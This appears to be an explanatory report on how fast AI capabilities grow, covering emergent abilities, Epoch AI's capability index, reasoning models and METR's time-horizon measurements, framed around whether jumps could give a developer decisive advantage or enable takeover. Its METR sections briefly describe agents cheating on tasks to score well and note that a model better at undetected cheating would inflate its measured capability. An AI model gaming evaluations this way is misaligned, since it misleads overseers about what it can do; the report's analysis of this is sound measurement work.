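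In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found jumps when they scored models by accuracy or exact match, but the same models improved smoothly and predictably when scored by the probability of each correct token (a word or part of a word).

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. These trends could cancel out in the overall score. In an invented example, scores might go 40%, 50%, 45%, 70% on easy questions and 30%, 20%, 25%, 30% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the average would go 35%, 35%, 35%, 50%, staying flat and then jumping. Wu and Lo used the separate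 curves to predict where the overall score would take off, so in this case a jump that seemed unpredictable had visible precursors.

Score curves alone can't settle the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises definitions like Wei's for describing how performance changes with model size but not the mechanisms inside the model.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines how abilities appear during training, using small open models of five sizes and ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for a task. In related work, Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size often either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the starting values, and that larger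 models were more likely to succeed.

This is probably the best evidence that some jumps are real. The average over many training runs could rise smoothly even if each model either had the ability or didn't. A company trains very few frontier models, so it could still see a sudden jump. But the largest model in those experiments had 410 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, so it is unclear how much of the random variation between runs remains in frontier models.

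Even a real threshold in model size does not necessarily produce a sudden jump over time. If an ability appears somewhere within a tenfold increase in compute, and the compute behind leading models grows fourfold to sixfold a year, those models take about 15 to 20 months to cross that range. The ability arrives abruptly only if a single new model crosses most of the range, or if nobody tests the models in between.

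### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Combining many tests reduces the influence of any one skill that appears abruptly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks to put models on one scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all 41, but some have taken both an old benchmark and a newer one. These overlaps let Epoch AI work out how much harder the newer benchmark is, and then compare models that have no tests in common.

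Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>)

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability (its ECI score), and *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α<sub>*b*</sub>, which specialists in educational testing call discrimination, determines how quickly the expected score changes as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from the benchmark results alone, without using release dates or compute, so a steady rise in ECI scores over time would not be built into the formula.

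A benchmark's slope affects whether a capability gain looks like a jump. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have about the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in estimated capability might therefore look like a breakthrough to someone who follows only ARC-AGI and like ordinary progress to someone who follows only WeirdML.

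The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale with two models, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Ratios on this scale are meaningless, as they are in Celsius, so GPT-5's 150 doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable than a model at 130.

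A 10-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but its effects outside the tests can differ greatly. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Ten points would then correspond to tasks four times as long. The formula doesn't measure money, research output or military power, so any of them could change sharply while the index rises at a steady rate.

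A single number also doesn't show how specialised a model is. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that tests working out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A sudden gain in one skill, such as hacking, could therefore leave the index almost unchanged.

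### Do jumps worth only months matter?

AI Impacts' cut-offs suit bridges and ships better than AI, which improves so fast that a ten-year cut-off can miss important jumps. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. If all 36 points had arrived on a single day, the jump would have equalled about six years of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured before reasoning models. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate jump, although the gain actually took more than three years.

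A jump that is large in years can also have little strategic importance. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the earlier record was about 1 mile. This was a 227-year jump in altitude, but the gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

For assessing decisive advantage, comparing a jump with the leads between developers makes more sense. If a follower is three months behind and the leader makes a discovery worth six months of progress that nobody else can copy, the lead triples to nine months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points on the index. That corresponds to tasks about 2.6 times as long, if the relationship between score and task length at the index's launch still holds. The same 7 points would have taken 14 months at the earlier pace,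 so anyone claiming a jump needs to say which trend they are using.

Jumps of a few months are therefore a reasonable worry, but they don't by themselves give anyone the power to defeat a rival. They are also hard to confirm in any single release, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the main candidate for a jump in 2026, because capability estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from about 159 to 166, a difference equal to more than five months of progress at the recent pace.

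## Did reasoning models break the trend in benchmark scores?

Reasoning models did break the trend, at least on the benchmarks with enough history to tell. The first ones, which OpenAI released in September 2024, put the public frontier about nine months ahead of its earlier trend, and the frontier has since risen roughly twice as fast as before. The faster growth has mattered more than the initial jump. However, part of the speed-up seems to have begun before there were any reasoning models, and nearly all the evidence for the speed-up comes from mathematics and programming.

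### What changed in the models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before answering. People had been prompting ordinary language models to work step by step for some time. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), OpenAI's o1 was new because its developers explicitly trained it to do this.

The training uses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a competition question with a known solution or a piece of software that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem. Training then makes the working that led to correct results more likely and the rest less likely, so nobody has to mark the working itself. In one widely used method, attempt *i* gets the score

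*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r* is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each of those two scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. The method therefore needs a model that is already good enough to succeed occasionally, and it is hard to apply to work such as a history essay, which has no answer key.

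Reasoning models also use far more computation on each answer, so a benchmark score now depends partly on how much computation the tester is willing to pay for. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes about 100 times as much computation as one with 100 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a test report on a model that Anthropic released in November 2026, says that the model at its highest setting wrote 275 million tokens to complete the firm's set of benchmarks, against a median of 73 million for comparable models. It took about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task.

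A few pairs of models show what reasoning training adds to an otherwise similar system. DeepSeek built its R1 model on the same base as its ordinary V3 model, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18% more training compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. Alibaba released reasoning and ordinary versions of one of its Qwen3 models on the same day in July 2025, and the reasoning version scored 144.8, compared with 139.0 for the ordinary one. The gain was much smaller in Google's early attempt, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose reasoning version scored 136.2 in January 2025, compared with 135.8 for an ordinary version two weeks later. When reasoning training worked well, it added about six points, or a year of progress at the pace of 2023 and 2024.

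### The public frontier from GPT-3.5 to o3

In an analysis that Epoch AI extended back to 2022, GPT-3.5 scores about 119 and GPT-4, from a year later, scores about 126. The record then hardly rose for almost a year. The table lists some later record-setting models, with scores from data Epoch AI collected in September 2026.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 |
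| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 |

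OpenAI's o1-preview, released the same day as o1-mini, scored slightly lower, at 135.8. The highest score rose about 17 points in the ten months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, compared with about 4 in the previous fifteen months. These figures are imprecise, however. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, so the highest score may have risen more in the year after GPT-4's release than the table shows.

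### When did the pace change?

Epoch AI has measured the change of pace in two ways, which give different dates. The earlier analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a record on release. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the records, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, the two-line fit scored better than a single straight line, with an evidence ratio of 13.5, and it did so in 90% of resampled datasets. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, at 1.3 to 3.1 times.

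The break in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview was released. The interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024, which is also before any reasoning model was public. Ho and colleagues used similar methods and also found a break in April 2024.

Part of the explanation is that the two lines must meet, so if scores jump in September, the lines can follow the jump only by starting to climb before it. A doubtful date in the data may have had the same effect. The earlier dataset lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but Epoch AI later gave the May version 127.2 and a September update 132.7. If the later dating is right, the first analysis recorded about five points of progress four months too soon.

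The later analysis separates the models by type and fits a line to the records of each. The line for ordinary models runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models starts with o1-mini and rises by 14 points a year. Because the two lines don't have to meet, this method can show a sudden jump in scores as well as a change of slope. The 6 and the earlier 8.3 estimate different quantities, because only the earlier analysis includes the rapid gains of 2022.

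But the 6-point average covers two very different years. Ordinary models gained only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then 11 in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The second gain is not far below the pace of reasoning models, which suggests that something other than reasoning was also speeding up progress in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the division between the two types isn't clean, because developers used more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer in the same few months that models began to produce long reasoning. Benchmark trends can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

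The change was also easy to miss. Ho and colleagues found that a forecaster who extended the existing trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's progress. When they ran their acceleration detector on the real data, it measured a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the 2 times required to flag an acceleration.

### Testing eight curves on unseen data

A bent line will almost always fit past data better than a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow them. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore tested whether curves fitted to early models could predict later ones. It used four measures:

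- the ECI;
- the logarithm of the time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR;
- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from the WeirdML tasks.

The slowest-growing of the eight candidate curves was a single straight line. Another was two unconnected lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once, at a date chosen by the software. The other five curved upwards to different degrees. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date.

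For each measure, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the first few models and recorded how far the curve's predictions missed all the later ones. It then added the next model to the early set, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off, a criterion it had chosen in advance. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, because an increase in the number of releases can by itself look like faster progress. It also checked whether removing any single model would change which curve predicted best.

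Separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is stronger evidence for acceleration than for a clean break at one date. Fitting the separate lines also required knowing which models were reasoning models, and a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

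WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line best predicted its scores. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

### How much was the step, and how much the slope?

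Epoch AI publishes the values of its two fitted lines, so the two effects can be separated. On 12 September 2024, the line for ordinary models was at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models began at 137.3. The step was therefore 4.7 points, or a little over nine months of progress at the old rate.

The discontinuity formula gives a similar answer for o1-mini alone. The model scored 6.6 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out twelve weeks earlier. At 6 points a year, that gain would take about 13 months, and subtracting the twelve weeks leaves a jump of about ten months. Given Epoch AI's interval for o1-mini's score, the jump could be anywhere from three months to about a year.

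By June 2026, the line for reasoning models stood at 162, while the line for ordinary models would have reached about 144 if it had continued. Only about a quarter of that 18-point difference comes from the original step. The rest comes from the steeper slope and built up over 21 months. The difference equals almost three years of progress at the old rate, although no single release contributed nearly that much. The comparison assumes that ordinary models would have kept to their average pace, which is doubtful because they gained rapidly in 2024. If they had gone on gaining 11 points a year after GPT-4.5, they would have reached about 152, and the difference would be about 10 points.

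The shift to reasoning models was milder than either camp's most dramatic scenario, but simple extrapolation would not have predicted it. Christiano argued that crowded, well-funded fields rarely produce giant jumps, and a step equal to nine months of progress fits that. DeepSeek had a reasoning model scoring above o1-mini within about four months. But the whole field's pace roughly doubled within about a year, so a three-month lead now means about 3.5 points, up from 1.5.

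### Will the curve flatten?

Ge and colleagues read the same period differently. A new technology often follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. They suggest that progress in ordinary language models was already levelling off when reasoning began a new S-curve. Two such curves in succession could look like unbroken exponential growth. On this view, progress will stall once the second curve levels off, unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

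Their model multiplies the two curves rather than adding them:

*h* = γ<sub>1</sub> × *b* × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × *r*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *b* is the S-curve for the base model and *r* is the S-curve for reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. The constants γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> set how much each curve contributes. Multiplication makes sense if reasoning adds little to a weak base model but greatly improves a strong one. If the base factor doubles and the reasoning factor triples, the model can handle tasks six times as long.

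They also prove that growth can only slow in a simplified version of the model, where several equal S-curves with evenly spaced turning points multiply together. With three curves, the logarithm of capability rises at a rate of about 3 at first, then 2 after the first turning point, 1 after the second, and 0 after the third. The fitted model can produce a speed-up like that of 2024 because reasoning switches on partway through.

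Ge and colleagues fitted the model to METR's results for 15 frontier models up to November 2025. It puts the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026 and then falls below it. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single plain S-curve, which passed its turning point in June 2025. This S-curve came much closer to the measured time horizons than METR's exponential did, but the comparison favours it because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons. The comparison also uses the same data the curves were fitted to. Ge and colleagues say that they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

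The plain S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point, around June 2025. METR's estimates for the best models at that time were between 90 and 110 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which was not among the 15 models, was 4.8 hours. That estimate's uncertainty range runs from under two hours to more than twenty, so it is evidence against the ceiling but does not refute it.

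The ECI can serve as an indirect check on the two-part model because it tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well. Under the model, the reasoning factor could at most double after June 2026, and the base could add less than one further doubling. When the index launched, one doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points. At that rate, the model allows between 5 and 10 more points, with gains slowing over time.

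No model released between late June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, and it looked as though scores might be flattening. The best of those models, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.6. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) then reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to models up to June gives 165 to 166 for September and about 168 for mid-November. New results can shift old scores on the index by a point or so, but the record was still close to the line. By late 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top two places.

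The flattening had not appeared in the scores a few months after it was due to begin. This is weak evidence against the S-curve model, because the model also allows for a gain of 3 or 4 points since June. The record of base models is probably a bigger problem for it. Ge and colleagues' account requires base models to have been slowing down by late 2024, but on the ECI those models had just had their best year since GPT-4. However, Epoch AI's test was poorly suited to detecting a gradual levelling off, because none of its eight candidates was an S-curve and its five smooth curves could only bend upwards.

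The disagreement is about whether people will keep finding new ideas. Anyone who extends the exponential trend assumes that someone will find a successor to reasoning before its gains run out. Ge and colleagues think past data can't settle whether that will happen, and they leave the question to people who know the field.

### How far beyond mathematics and programming?

The three measures that sped up are heavily weighted towards mathematics and programming. Epoch AI points out that developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, and that a program can check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The ECI is broader than the other two measures, but Ho and colleagues think its benchmarks are probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning too.

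WeirdML complicates this explanation because its programming tasks are marked automatically. If the speed-up really is missing there, checkable answers aren't enough, and the gains may also depend on giving the model many attempts and good tools. That would matter outside the laboratory, where a model can't always undo a mistake in a live system and try again.

Progress is uneven even within the checkable subjects. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for some fields, on the same scale as the general index. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Lee puts the older Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, with 167, although that model is two points behind on the general index. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score is what would be expected of a model released a few months later. Developers can also tune a model to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Epoch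 Capabilities Index* acknowledges that this makes some models look more capable than they are.

The same models do less well on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. This doesn't show whether progress has sped up, because models can fall short of an employee today and still be improving twice as fast as they were in 2023. To find out, researchers would need a test of office work that they had also given to models from before September 2024, and that is hard enough that current models don't all score near the top. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study is the shortage of benchmarks with that kind of range.

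## How fast is the length of tasks AI can complete growing?

The length of software tasks that the best AI models can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and has recently doubled about every four. Both figures come from METR, which measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Up to the end of 2025, METR's data show no clear jump worth more than about three months of progress. In early 2026, the leading models became too good for METR's tasks to measure precisely. Evidence also suggests that agents can reliably handle only much shorter tasks in everyday work at OpenAI and Google.

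### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, drawn from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task has to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

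METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it run code and use other tools, which makes it an agent. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it scored well by cheating, and change those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

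*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The curve has the same shape as the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with the logarithm of human time in place of benchmark difficulty.

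Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths, which makes 60 runs per length.

| Human time | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 48 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% | 20% |

A curve with *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1 fits these results exactly. It gives the agent a 50% horizon of two hours, an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But someone planning an operation that allows no second try, such as disabling a rival's defences, would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

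Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

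METR chose task length because it predicts success well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents fail more often because they can't string many actions together than because they lack the skill for any single action. If so, halving the error rate should roughly double the horizon. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that makes a fatal mistake on 0.5% of steps has the same chance of completing 138.

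### From seven months to less than four

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, later estimated a faster pace, with a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on 228 tasks. It had added 73 tasks to the previous set, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR ran 14 models on the new set and kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. For models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to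 161 days.

The table gives some of the January values in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
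| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the originals, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. So the drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131 came mainly from a change in what METR was measuring.

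In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme fits) it used to fit the curves, so its later values aren't exactly comparable with those in the table. That month Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a larger set of tasks, with more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

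| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The November figure is about 110 days, between the two faster estimates from January. It suggests that the quick pace of 2024 and 2025 has continued, but it isn't good evidence of a further speed-up, because the choice of starting year alone moved the January estimate by more than the November figure differs from either of those two.

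### Is there a jump in the series?

Task length doubled in the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, according to the new-task values in the table. Under the discontinuity formula, with a trend of one doubling every 131 days, this put o3 almost three months ahead of schedule. GPT-5 then arrived almost exactly on schedule, and Claude Opus 4.5 was about a month late. The intervals are wide compared with these differences, since an error of a factor of two equals more than four months of progress. Some of that error cancels in comparisons between models that attempted the same tasks.

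Developers were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning they used, and Greenblatt had thought this might cause a jump to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. But GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the scale METR then used. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

The evidence is much weaker for early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours, the model was about three months ahead of the 131-day trend. At the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, it would have been two months behind. At the top, 66 hours, it would have been more than a year ahead. This calculation treats Opus 4.5's horizon as exact, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

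The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks. The collection had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which it usually fails. Otherwise the estimate depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and an agent completes 80% of them. If *k* is 1.5, its 50% horizon is 40 hours. If *k* is 0.7, it is 116 hours. The results on a few long tasks largely determine which figure METR would report.

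This can hide a jump, because two models that both complete nearly every task will have overlapping intervals even if one is far more capable. It can also make a small gain look like a jump, because a model that solves two or three more of the longest tasks may appear far more capable when it is only slightly more reliable. Even without saturation, repeated tests give different results. When METR moved to new testing software and measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 again on the same tasks, its estimated horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. The model had not changed, but the increase equals about two months of progress on the 131-day trend.

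In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Both were added on the same day, so the chart was least precise in the range needed to judge whether that model was a jump in capability.

Equal multiples of time may not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models moved through most of this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude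 3.7 Sonnet. If horizons have doubled at least as fast since then, the underlying ability has probably been growing faster than before.

The EA Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* takes the objection further, arguing that although a better score usually means a better model, no benchmark can show how much better. For instance, if a model could make scientific breakthroughs even occasionally, that would matter far more than any later rise in its success rate. But the smooth curve up to the end of 2025 shows that the particular skills METR tests improved without a visible break, which is evidence about whether those skills are likely to surprise developers.

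If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a developer three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a follower can, up from about 1.35 times when that length doubled every seven months.

### How far to trust the hours

Many of the figures for how long the tasks take people are estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November set are estimates too. A claim that GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work therefore depends largely on someone's estimate of how long that work would take a person.

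*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, and would change by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. Such an error would not change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number.

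METR also leaves out failed human attempts when calculating task lengths. People who gave up might have needed much longer, so counting only the successes makes a task look easier than it was. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts. The recorded times would then be too short by a margin that grows with difficulty, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

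Another difficulty is deciding which of the agent's successes are legitimate. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. These decisions can affect the horizon a good deal. Suppose an agent appears to complete half of all 16-hour tasks, and reviewers reject one in five of those successes. Its success rate on those tasks falls from 50% to 40%, and its horizon, estimated from them alone with *k* = 1, falls from 16 hours to about 11. If a model became better at cheating without getting caught, its measured horizon would rise even if it had not become more capable.

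METR's human times can also be a misleading guide to an employee's workload because the people it hires, like new recruits, know little or nothing about the project beforehand. Someone who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs have neither. METR found early on that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. For instance, software can pass all its tests and still be too badly organised to maintain. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

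People can easily overlook these limits when they share the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that many who post it imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

In the November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers might use. METR staff scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

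The models are improving at this kind of work, however. METR now rates Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it rated the models' designs "clearly below the bar". The new rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard METR would apply to its own research. There are also too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

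The weakness matters for takeover because automating AI research includes choosing research directions, and a model that can't do this well still needs people to decide what to work on. But a group of people who supply that judgement could already use agents for the long, checkable parts of a project, such as searching software for flaws.

### Are horizons much shorter in real work?

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the work employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are about six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

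OpenAI accepts the general point. It published its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and Newsroom America reports that the company found models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original ones. The results also depend heavily on the type of work, so a single time horizon can't describe them all. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

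Google's own assessment is similar. The section headings of its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), state that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. This fits with agents being useful for parts of a project but unreliable for the whole, though it doesn't establish the nine-minute figure. Anthropic has not released comparable data, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

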